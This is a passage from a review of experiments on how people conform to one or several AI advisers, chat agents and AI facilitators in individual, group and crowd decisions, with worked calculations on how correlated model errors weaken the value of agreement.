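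When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards. This is a correlation from an exploratory analysis of many conversational habits, and it only just reached statistical significance. Testing whether the questions caused the difference would require randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers.

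*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of how well doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. After AI became routine, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study only compared results before and after the change, so different patients or heavier workloads could also have lowered the rate. Ruling these out would require a comparison with doctors who had kept working without AI.

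## Several AI advisers that agree or disagree

Shaw and Nave's participants had one chatbot, and nothing on the screen contradicted it when it was wrong. Outside the laboratory, someone who doubts a model's answer can put the same question to other models. They have a reason to reconsider if the answers differ, and will probably feel more confident if the answers match. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how likely the models are to make the same mistake.

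### Asch's lines

In the 1950s Solomon Asch studied how a unanimous group affects one person's judgement. He showed people a line and asked which of several others had the same length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on some rounds they all named the same wrong line. Tsuchiya and Baba cite his result that participants went along with the group on 37% of trials on average. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, participants followed the majority much less often.

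Since people could see the right answer for themselves, much of this conformity was presumably normative, meaning that they went along to avoid being the odd one out. A panel of AI advisers should exert less of this pressure, because people do not have to face the chatbots afterwards. It could still exert informational influence, particularly on hard questions.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites experiments with robots that gave mixed results. One robot version of Asch's experiment found no significant conformity, another found that people conformed to a group of robots, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

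### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba used much harder questions than Asch did. Each of their 348 participants, all from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, answered 50 questions of one kind. Some predicted whether an American in the mid-1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each question, participants made a prediction, read the advice and predicted again. Their first predictions were right 64% of the time.

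The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that produce an answer through a series of questions about the case. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but different trees were wrong on different cases. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of the main reasons for each answer.

In the first study, 260 people had one, three or five AI advisers. Accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and people with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one on any task.

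If the trees' errors had been independent, copying the majority would have given 78% accuracy with three advisers and 84% with five. All the trees learned from the same 500 cases, so the real figures were probably lower. Participants had to show that they had read each adviser's explanation before they could continue, which must have become tiring with five advisers and 50 cases.

How much the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when it contradicted their own.

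| Prediction | One adviser | Three, all agree | Three, split 2–1 | Five, all agree | Five, split 4–1 | Five, split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

It is partly reasonable to rely less on advisers when they disagree. If the advisers are equally accurate and err independently, opposing votes cancel and only the margin matters. A 2–1 or 3–2 majority is then as reliable as a single adviser, and a 4–1 majority is as reliable as a unanimous three. But people followed narrow majorities less often than they followed a single adviser, and they followed a 4–1 majority less often than a unanimous three. They seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself as well as to the margin. This may also have been reasonable, because advisers tend to split on harder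 cases, where each is less reliable than usual.

### What one dissenting adviser protects against

Someone who is more reluctant to follow a majority will keep more right answers and more wrong ones. Tsuchiya and Baba's results for panels of three show both effects. In the table, the majority's answer counts as the advice.

| Prediction | Over-reliance, all agree | Over-reliance, one dissents | Under-reliance, all agree | Under-reliance, one dissents |
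|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

Adding one dissenting AI adviser roughly halved over-reliance, a large effect similar to that of a dissenter in Asch's conformity experiments. It also raised under-reliance by 22 to 44 percentage points. People who initially disagreed with the majority of advisers were no more accurate in their final answers with a dissenter than without one. On the income task, their final accuracy was 51% with a dissenter and 57% without.

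With five advisers, there is less evidence that a lone dissenter protects people from over-reliance. People switched significantly less often after a 4–1 split than after a unanimous verdict on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the split did not significantly reduce over-reliance on any task. On reoffending, people adopted the majority's correct answer 68% of the time when all five advisers agreed and only 35% when one dissented, yet over-reliance was no lower with a dissenter (50%) than without one (42%).

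When the five advisers split 3–2, people's accuracy did not change significantly after advice on any task, and their confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and overload. A simpler explanation is that a 3–2 vote on a hard case gives people very little useful information.

Asch decided when his helpers would agree, but Tsuchiya and Baba observed agreement as it occurred, which weakens their comparisons. Unanimous cases were often easier, and unanimous mistakes were probably too rare to give a precise over-reliance rate for each participant. An experiment that assigned participants the same wrong majority with or without a dissenter would show how much the dissenter reduces over-reliance.

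### Faces, names and felt pressure

In their second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave 88 new participants panels of three advisers with photographs, human names and a conversational tone. These participants were no more accurate than those with plain advisers, and they did not follow the majority significantly more often. They rated the advisers as more useful on dating, and they felt more strongly that their decisions on income were their own.

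People reported little pressure in either study. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the AI's pushiness between about 1 and 1.6 on average in every group, whether they had one adviser or five. In a few groups, people who felt more pressure or thought the AI was more intelligent also switched more often. However, only three of the 18 such correlations in the first study were statistically significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

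Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that their participants partly counted votes and partly conformed. In either case, participants treated agreement as a sign that the answer was right, which is informational influence. The ratings give little evidence that many were trying to please the advisers.

### Moral dilemmas and a supposed AI

Comparing what people say in front of others with what they write privately is the clearest way to distinguish the two kinds of influence. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, made this comparison with 165 people in Moscow, who judged 18 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each action on a five-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "absolutely necessary". On 12 of the dilemmas, other voices gave answers that contradicted the usual moral view.

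One group heard those answers from six people on a video call, all working for the researchers. Another heard them from a supposed AI, and a third heard the same AI give the answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, played by a hidden assistant. A fourth group heard no other answers. Participants in the first three groups spoke their answer aloud and then wrote it on a form.

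| Source of the planted answers | Mean distance from the planted answers | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

A smaller distance from the planted answers means more conformity. Venerina and colleagues describe this measure inconsistently, because they also say that the baseline came from the uninfluenced group, in which case a smaller distance would mean less conformity. Their conclusions fit only if the distance is measured from the planted answers.

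The AI that gave no reasons had significantly less influence than the other two sources. The AI that gave reasons and the six people did not differ significantly (p = 0.60), which the researchers describe as functional equivalence. But with about 40 people in each group, the data would also fit a difference of about 0.3 points in favour of the human majority. The paper does not report how far the uninfluenced group was from the planted answers, so readers can't tell how much any of the sources moved people, or whether the AI that gave no reasons moved them at all.

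More than half of the time, people who had heard six other people answer wrote a different answer from the one they had said aloud, which is what normative influence would produce. People who had heard the AI nearly always wrote what they had said. One participant explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

If the AI's reasons did change people's answers, they changed what people would write in private. A secret ballot would therefore recover many of the views that the six people had suppressed, but few of those that the AI had changed.

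The experiment does not show that AI is especially persuasive. Unlike the six people, the AI with reasons explained its answers, and the same arguments from a person might have worked as well or better. Participants also answered aloud to an experimenter in every condition, which may have made some of them reluctant to give an unpopular answer. The experiment included only one AI adviser, so it did not test the effect of several agreeing.

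### Chat agents that argue together

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chat agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, the researchers kept the arguments and their order the same whether one agent presented them all or several took turns.

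In one study, people who faced three AI agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift people's views significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt like an attack on people's freedom to choose, which made some of them hold more firmly to their own view. With only about 30 people in each group, the difference between three and five agents may also be due to chance.

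In questionnaires, people who talked to five agents reported more normative influence than those who talked to one, but no more informational influence. About a fifth of those who talked to five agents described feeling pressure to agree, compared with one of the 31 people who talked to a single agent.

The number of agents may not have been the only source of the pressure. A host agent ran the discussion, and two participants recalled it pointing out that the other agents all agreed. The people with five agents were also about seven years younger on average, and in that group younger people tended to report more normative influence. Song and colleagues' example of an informational question covers only whether the agents' opinion influenced the person's decision, not whether the person thought the opinion was more likely to be true.

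Song's participants discussed policy and social questions, while Tsuchiya and Baba's made predictions that were right or wrong. This difference could explain why Song found normative influence and Tsuchiya and Baba found mostly informational influence. Lee and Lee (2026) used both kinds of question in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*. Each of their 127 participants discussed one factual claim and one question of values with three GPT-4o agents, and reported an opinion and a confidence level after each of four rounds.

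In one condition, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, two agents agreed with the participant and one disagreed. The third condition began the same way, but one of the two supporting agents switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual claims, three opponents changed people's opinions fastest and most, and a single opponent changed them least. These differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values, which suggests that people used agreement among the agents mainly as evidence of what was true. However, Lee and Lee's main comparison counted movement both toward and away from the agents, so some of the measured change came from participants who became more convinced of their original view.

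When other agents joined the lone opponent, people's confidence rose later and ended higher than in the group where the opponent stayed alone. Some participants felt that evidence was building up as the agents switched sides. Others found the unexplained switching suspicious and trusted the agents less.

Lee and Lee say that dissent from a minority made people change their minds more slowly. But their lone dissenter argued against the participant, while two other agents supported the participant. Asch's dissenter sided with the participant against a wrong majority. People with two supporters would be expected to change their minds more slowly, so the experiment does not show that a dissenting AI protects anyone from a mistaken consensus.

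Sasaki and Inaba came closer to testing that. They had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that urged them to eat more healthily. In three of the four conditions, the AI also tried to persuade a second agent called Yuu, which began by raising doubts. Yuu gave in on the third turn in two of these conditions and kept resisting to the end in the other.

People's willingness to accept the advice rose sharply at the turn when Yuu, the second agent, gave in. When Yuu held out, people's intentions to eat well improved by 0.36 points less, on a five-point scale, than when there was no second agent. When Yuu gave in, their intentions did not improve significantly more than when there was no second agent. The evidence that a second agent weakens persuasion by holding out is therefore stronger than the evidence that it strengthens persuasion by giving in.

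Yuu's resistance might have worked through either kind of influence, because Yuu raised objections as well as refusing to agree. The conditions where Yuu gave in provide better evidence of a social effect. A friendly chat beforehand about another habit, such as sleep or exercise, made Yuu's later agreement more effective by 0.43 points, although the chat provided no evidence about diet. The advice to eat well was presumably sound, so a dissenting AI again made people less receptive to good advice. The same problem could affect AI systems that play devil's advocate in group discussions.

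### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the majority leads by m votes, the probability that it is right is

**pᵐ / (pᵐ + qᵐ)**

For advisers who are each right 70% of the time, this gives the majority a 70% chance of being right with a lead of one vote, 93% with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of five. Agreement among independent advisers is strong evidence because they would rarely all make the same mistake by chance.

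Even good advisers will often disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) extends the theorem to calculate how often users would see a split, defined as at least two votes on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, users would see a split 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. Users who took every split as a sign of failure would therefore often distrust a reliable panel.

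As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. Sasahara and colleagues show that which happens faster depends on whether p, each adviser's chance of being right, is above or below 0.8. With K advisers and q = 1 − p, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ, and the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pᴷ. The rates are equal when 4q = p, which gives p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%.

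Users can apply this calculation to recognise advisers that are too much alike. If a panel splits much less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, and the questions are not simply easy, its members probably share their errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit". They also point out that shared errors can produce more panels that are unanimously wrong, which look the same as panels that are unanimously right.

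A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose all the advisers give the same answer on a share r of questions, because they have the same source, and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then r. The results below are for advisers who are right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation r | Unanimous panel of three is right | Unanimous panel of five is right | All five are wrong |
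|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 99% | 0.2% of questions |
| 0.2 | 84% | 82% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 74% | 15% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes unanimous mistakes among five advisers about 25 times as common. In the two middle rows, five advisers who all agree are slightly less reliable than three who all agree, because five independent advisers rarely agree and their unanimity makes a common source more likely. This difference between five and three depends on the model, since errors can overlap in other ways, but whenever errors overlap, an extra adviser adds less than the independent calculation suggests. Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 was for forecasts, but if models' answers to yes-or-no questions were as closely related, agreement among them would add very little to one model's answer.

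Members of a human panel usually differ in training and experience, and adding one takes effort. Five AI advisers, by contrast, can easily be the same model opened in five chat windows or given five names. Running the same model again can expose answers it gives almost at random, because these will vary, but it can't expose a mistake the model makes every time.

### Whether people allow for this

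To discount agreement correctly, people need to know that the advisers are alike and act on that knowledge. Song's results suggest that some do. People who heard the same arguments from five agents reported no more informational influence than those who heard them from one, which is appropriate when the extra agents add no information. Song and colleagues think people may have seen the agents as one system repeating itself. But people who heard from three agents still changed their opinions more than those who heard from one, so any discounting was only partial.

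Lee and Lee's participants also considered whether the agents were independent. Some concluded that the agents were coordinating against them and became more resistant. Others dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the lone opponent more seriously. Yet on factual claims, agreement among three agents running on the same model quickly shifted people's opinions.

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched their answers only slightly more often when all five advisers agreed than when all three did. If the advisers were independent, going from three to five would cut the chance that a unanimous panel is wrong from about 7% to about 1%. Participants may have suspected that the trees were similar, or three may have been enough to convince most of those willing to change their minds.

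Research on non-AI signals gives more reason for concern. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

None of the experiments with AI panels varied what people knew about the advisers' common origins. A direct test would show everyone the same unanimous wrong answer, but tell some people it came from one model under three names and others that it came from three unrelated models. If both groups switched to that answer equally often, people would be responding to the number of advisers and ignoring whether they were independent. A second opinion would then not protect people on questions where the models share an error, because no adviser would dissent.

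## Groups that deliberate with an AI facilitator or AI members

Most people in the experiments so far made their decisions alone, even when several AI advisers tried to influence them. In a group, one member may spot a mistake in an AI's answer and warn the others, or a member who trusts the answer may persuade everyone else to accept it.

The effect on group deliberation probably depends on the AI's role. An AI that recommends an answer exposes every member to the same possible error, which is a premise of the conformity argument. An AI that only manages the discussion, such as by summarising it or inviting quiet members to speak, gives the group no answer to copy, though it may affect how readily members agree. An AI that takes part as a member adds its own views to the discussion, and several copies of it could form a bloc.

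### The same recommendation for groups and individuals

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who received the same AI advice. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 small groups, which had to agree on a prediction in a chat room. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that many American states have used.

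Groups matched COMPAS's prediction more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases in the researchers' pool, so matching it more often would add nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. When groups overruled a wrong prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Groups whose members had judged cases differently in an earlier test relied on COMPAS less than groups of like-minded people, but were no more accurate.

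Judging from the chat logs, some members used COMPAS's prediction as a starting point, and some groups used it to break ties when members disagreed. Breaking ties this way can be sensible. Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently. They will disagree on 72% of yes-or-no questions, and on those questions the majority will be right only 60% of the time, no more often than one person alone. Letting an AI decide these cases improves the group's accuracy if the AI is right on more than 60% of them. An AI that is right on 90% of them would raise the group's overall accuracy from 65% to 86%, while one that is right on 57% would lower it to 63%. Either way, the AI would decide most of the group's cases, and other committees that used it in the same way would make many of the same mistakes.

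Groups could also match COMPAS more often without being more influenced by it. If three people would each independently reach its answer 65% of the time without seeing it, their majority would reach it 72% of the time. Chiang and colleagues had no groups without AI, so they can't rule this out. They also moved people who had waited more than five minutes for teammates into the individual condition, so the group and individual samples may not have been fully comparable.

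### An AI that argues against the AI

If groups accept an AI's recommendation too readily, a second AI could argue against it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They asked 120 groups of two or three people to predict whether people would reoffend. Members made their own predictions, saw one from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

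The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes. In the pool of cases for the group task, it was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The practice cases included no defendants of the kind it handled badly, so participants could not discover the weakness beforehand.

In most groups, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. It objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the answer most members had first given, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or kept replying during the discussion. Of these four versions, only the one that objected to RiskComp and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a chatbot.

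That improvement was at most about 7 percentage points and barely significant (p = 0.047), which is weak evidence when researchers test four versions. It also came mainly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had been trained on, so the chatbot helped least with unfamiliar kinds, where groups most needed a warning. Members who had argued with the chatbot rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, although their groups were the most accurate. Groups that judged the chatbot by how the discussion felt would therefore probably stop using it.

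Objecting to the majority had no significant effect on how well groups used RiskComp's advice. This may be because the majority agreed with the advice in some cases but not others, so objecting could push a group either away from it or toward it.

### Hidden profiles

Groups can also fail because members don't tell one another what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are tasks that members can solve only by pooling facts each holds privately. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) give the September 11 attacks as a real example, because different American agencies held clues to the plot but none had all of them.

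In their own experiment, groups of three people chose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as publications and teaching. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone could see the same four attributes, and each person could also see two that the others could not. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person could see.

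| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All information combined | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each person starts with a different favourite, and only the combined information shows that A is best. If Person 1 forgets to mention A's exceptional teaching but everyone shares everything else, all three candidates appear to have three exceptional ratings and the group has no reason to prefer A.

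Groups tend to spend their time on facts that everyone already knows, partly because more people can mention them. In a group of three, if each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members may also discount facts that contradict their first preference, or settle on a favourite before hearing the facts that only one member knows.

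### A facilitator that did not know the answer

Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 groups to have no AI, an AI that messaged each member privately, or an AI that posted messages to the whole group, with 46 groups in each condition. After new messages, the AI (GPT-5) scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a different candidate. It intervened only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. The only candidate ratings it had were those that members mentioned, so it could not identify the best candidate in advance.

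Without AI, 32.6% of groups voted unanimously for the right candidate. They would have done about as well if all three members had adopted the first choice of one member picked at random. With either form of AI, the rate was 56.5% (p = 0.022 for each comparison with no AI).

Private and shared messages seem to have changed the discussions in different ways. Members could reveal up to six private facts about the right candidate. On average they revealed 1.7 without AI, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with shared messages, and only the increase with shared messages was significant. After adjusting for how much each group had discussed, the researchers found that groups with private messages repeated facts known to every member about half as often as groups without AI.

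Both forms of AI also led groups to send nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice, and more groups voted unanimously. This could mean more unanimous mistakes, which Córdova and colleagues do not report separately. Their odds ratios for unanimity match 23, 37 and 38 unanimous groups in the three conditions, and subtracting the groups that were right gives the number that were unanimously wrong.

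| | No AI | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The share of groups that were unanimously wrong rose from 17% to 24% with private messages and 26% with shared ones, but this increase could easily be due to chance. The share with split votes fell much more, from half to less than a fifth.

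Groups that agreed were right about as often with AI as without it, so the higher success rate came mostly from more groups reaching agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for A, so a group that voted 2–1 for A counted as a failure. If many of the 23 split groups without AI had a majority for A, the AI would have improved majority decisions by less than the reported 24 points.

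The payment rule also favoured agreement. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus only if all three voted for the best candidate. Someone who preferred A but expected the other two to vote for B had a reason to vote for B too, since voting for A would then rule out the bonus. This incentive was the same in all three conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own. But it means that a unanimous vote doesn't prove that all three believed in the choice, and that an AI could raise the success rate partly by helping members see which candidate the others would support.

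Some groups chose correctly without pooling enough facts. In 15 of the 26 groups that succeeded with private messages, at most one member had seen enough ratings to put A ahead. The same was true of 10 of the 26 successful groups with shared messages and 6 of the 15 without AI. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped members take seriously the facts that contradicted their first choice. The other members may also have deferred to the one member who had good reason to prefer A.

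The AI's instructions gave it help that an assistant in an ordinary meeting would lack. They listed the attributes on which the members it was helping held private information, but not the ratings. They also required it to summarise the discussion by counting each candidate's exceptional ratings. That count determined the right answer, so a summary could practically reveal the answer once members had shared their facts.

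Nearly everyone in the AI conditions saw a summary, so the experiment can't show whether it also helped when the AI prompted quiet members or argued the other side. No group received a simple shared table to fill in, which might have worked just as well.

Participants preferred the shared facilitator, rating it higher than the private one on seven of eight questions. Some who received private messages disliked that the AI told each member something different. This may matter more in a real committee, where members could suspect that a private assistant was steering the others.

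### More shared facts without better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a larger experiment. They asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. Some groups had no help and some saw a single reminder to share information. Others had a facilitator, either GPT-4o or an extra participant with no special training.

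Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% without help. GPT-4o seems to have helped mainly by getting silent members to speak. It addressed someone directly in every group, while 23% of the human facilitators never did. Some participants found this useful, but one said it felt as if the AI had "singled me out".

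The additional facts did not lead to better decisions. Among groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% without help, 30% with a human facilitator and 21% with the reminder. These differences could be due to chance, but a rough 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4o runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, so an improvement as large as the one Córdova and colleagues found is unlikely in this task.

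Many of these groups had enough information to choose well. If they had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of the groups without help would have picked the best city, so the extra facts seldom changed which city had the best count. Facts about the city members initially preferred were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the other two.

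The most obvious difference between the two experiments is in the members' initial preferences. Alsobay and colleagues gave every member facts that favoured the same wrong city, so nobody had a reason to argue for the best one. In the hiring task, members started with three different favourites, and one member already preferred the right candidate. They also had an explicit rule for combining the ratings, while the groups choosing a city had to judge for themselves how much high humidity or friendly residents should count.

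The facilitators and the incentives differed too. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, regardless of need, and its messages averaged 79 words. It was told to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons, but not to argue for an unpopular option. Alsobay and colleagues paid participants the same amount whatever they chose. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so it is unclear which mattered.

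The results of the hiring task suggest another explanation. In about 90% of the groups choosing a city, all members reported the same group decision. If a facilitator helps mainly by turning disagreement into agreement, it could do little for these groups, which needed someone to question a choice they had agreed on too early.

### Statements written for a group

A facilitator has more influence over the outcome when it also writes down what the group thinks. An early example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Alsobay and colleagues say it used a language model to draft consensus statements on social and political issues over several rounds. Córdova and colleagues contrast their facilitator, which left the decision to the members, with systems in which groups approve AI-drafted statements.

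An AI facilitator that drafts a group's statement can weaken dissent without favouring either side. Suppose seven members of a group want a new tax and three oppose it because it would hurt poor households. One draft might support the tax on condition that poor households receive relief. Another might say only that taxes should be fair. All ten members could approve either draft, but the second hides what they disagreed about. Counting approvals therefore doesn't show whether a statement includes the minority's objection. Checking that requires comparing the statement with opinions that members wrote down beforehand.

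### AI agents as members

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that took part on the same terms as people. Groups of 24 played a description game for 40 rounds. In each round, players were paired at random and shown the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each wrote a one-sentence description, then saw their partner's and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned the human players more money. No description was right or wrong, so the game measured only whether the group developed a common way of describing the figure.

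The 127 human participants came from Chinese universities and wrote in English. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not which ones. The agents in the main comparison all ran on the same Qwen model. In the table, higher numbers mean that the group's descriptions in the last round were more similar.

| Share of AI agents | Human players | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
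| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

Members came to use similar descriptions both in the groups with the fewest agents and in those with the most, but the kinds of description differed. With three agents among 24 players, the shared vocabulary included words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with 18 agents it was mostly geometric terms such as "triangle" and "square". Where agents made up at least a third of a group, people moved further toward the agents' original descriptions than the agents moved toward the people's.

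Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their first sentences being much more alike than people's, and to their changing their wording less over the game. People who met several agents therefore kept seeing similar sentences, and could earn more by writing something similar. This supports the third step of the conformity argument, that different people receive similar output, at least when every agent is a copy of one model.

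Chen and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions in groups where a third of the players were AI. Adoptive agents tended to copy their partners' wording, while persistent agents kept their own. The researchers divided the agents' contribution to the ideas in the final descriptions by their contribution to the words. This ratio was 0.34 for adoptive agents, 0.60 for agents without special instructions and 1.30 for persistent ones. Persistent agents thus had more influence over how the group saw the figure, but they reduced final similarity by about 10%. Adoptive agents did not change it significantly.

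Agents running on a smaller Qwen model had less influence, and the final similarity in their group was 0.73 instead of 0.53. Chen and colleagues think this model was too weak to keep its descriptions consistent, so people converged among themselves.

All these figures are uncertain because, judging by the numbers of participants, each condition had only one group. Players in the same group copy one another, so a single memorable description could raise the whole group's score. Another group with the same share of agents might have converged much more or much less. The drop at 33% and 50% may therefore be due to those particular groups, and only repeated sessions could show whether the share of agents caused it.

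People in the group where 75% of members were agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with 12.5%, even though they had come to use it. In other groups, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but this wasn't true in the 75% group. That group included only six people. Everyone was also paid to match their partners, so people may have adopted the agents' wording for that reason, without being persuaded by it.

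The game had no right answer, so it can't show whether AI members make groups less accurate. Chiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which an AI could discuss and vote as an equal member of a group. People still treated it as secondary because it was poor at taking part in the discussion. Zheng's experiment predates current models, which converse much better.

Córdova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which professionals at one company developed product ideas. Individuals with an AI teammate performed about as well as human teams without AI, but teams with AI did not perform significantly better than teams without it. For this kind of work, an AI may provide much of what a human colleague would, and so help people working alone more than people who already have a team.

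## Crowds whose members consult similar models

Many collective judgements involve no discussion. A forecasting website, for instance, combines answers that people gave separately. Its members can't persuade one another or catch each other's mistakes, so their errors become alike only through things they share, such as training, news sources and the models they consult.

### Better individuals and a worse average

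An earlier example showed that advice from one shared model can make every member of a crowd more accurate but the crowd less accurate. That model was only as accurate as each person, but a more accurate one can do the same harm, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity. Their errors are independent and have a variance of 100, so a typical estimate misses by about 10. They all consult one model, whose error has a variance of 25, so it typically misses by 5. Each person then averages their own estimate with the model's.

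Halving an error cuts its variance to a quarter, so each person's expected squared error falls from 100 to 100/4 + 25/4 = 31.25. The crowd's expected squared error rises from 100/100 = 1 to 6.5, with 0.25 from the personal errors and 6.25 from the model's.

Suppose the people also share an error of their own, with a variance of 9, perhaps because they all read the same misleading report. Averaging can't remove that error, so the crowd's error has a variance of 10 before it gets the model's advice. If the model's error is unrelated to this shared error, the advice helps the crowd as well.

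| Expected squared error | One person alone | One person with advice | Crowd alone | Crowd with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared human error | 100 | 31.25 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Shared human error of variance 9 | 109 | 33.5 | 10 | 8.75 |

In general, if the unaided crowd's average has an expected squared error of C, the model has one of M, and everyone gives the model a weight of w, the crowd's error becomes

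**(1 − w)²C + w²M**

If members give the model's advice a weight of one half, the advice makes the crowd's average less accurate whenever M is more than three times C. A model can therefore be much more accurate than every member and still make the crowd's average worse, because that average was already more accurate than the model.

The best weight to give the model is higher for each person than for the crowd. In the first case, each person does best with a weight of 0.8, which cuts their own error to 20, but if everyone uses that weight, the crowd's error rises to 16. The crowd does best when everyone uses a weight of about 0.04. With the shared human error, the crowd's best weight rises to 0.29, still far below the best weight for an individual.

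As in the earlier example, the crowd's gain disappears if the model's error is slightly correlated with the error people already share. Here a correlation of about 0.17 is enough.

Psychologists studied a similar loss of independence before people had chatbots to consult. Spiro cites a standard reference, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), in his account of how merely seeing other people's predictions can make opinions less varied and the crowd less accurate. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, when a crowd starts out biased, people who learn the others' estimates move toward the most common values. The estimates then cluster more tightly around the wrong answer, and the crowd appears to agree. Unlike other members' estimates, a model may provide information that nobody in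 the crowd had.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

People who use different companies' models would keep more of their independence if those models make different mistakes. Spiro tested this with 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

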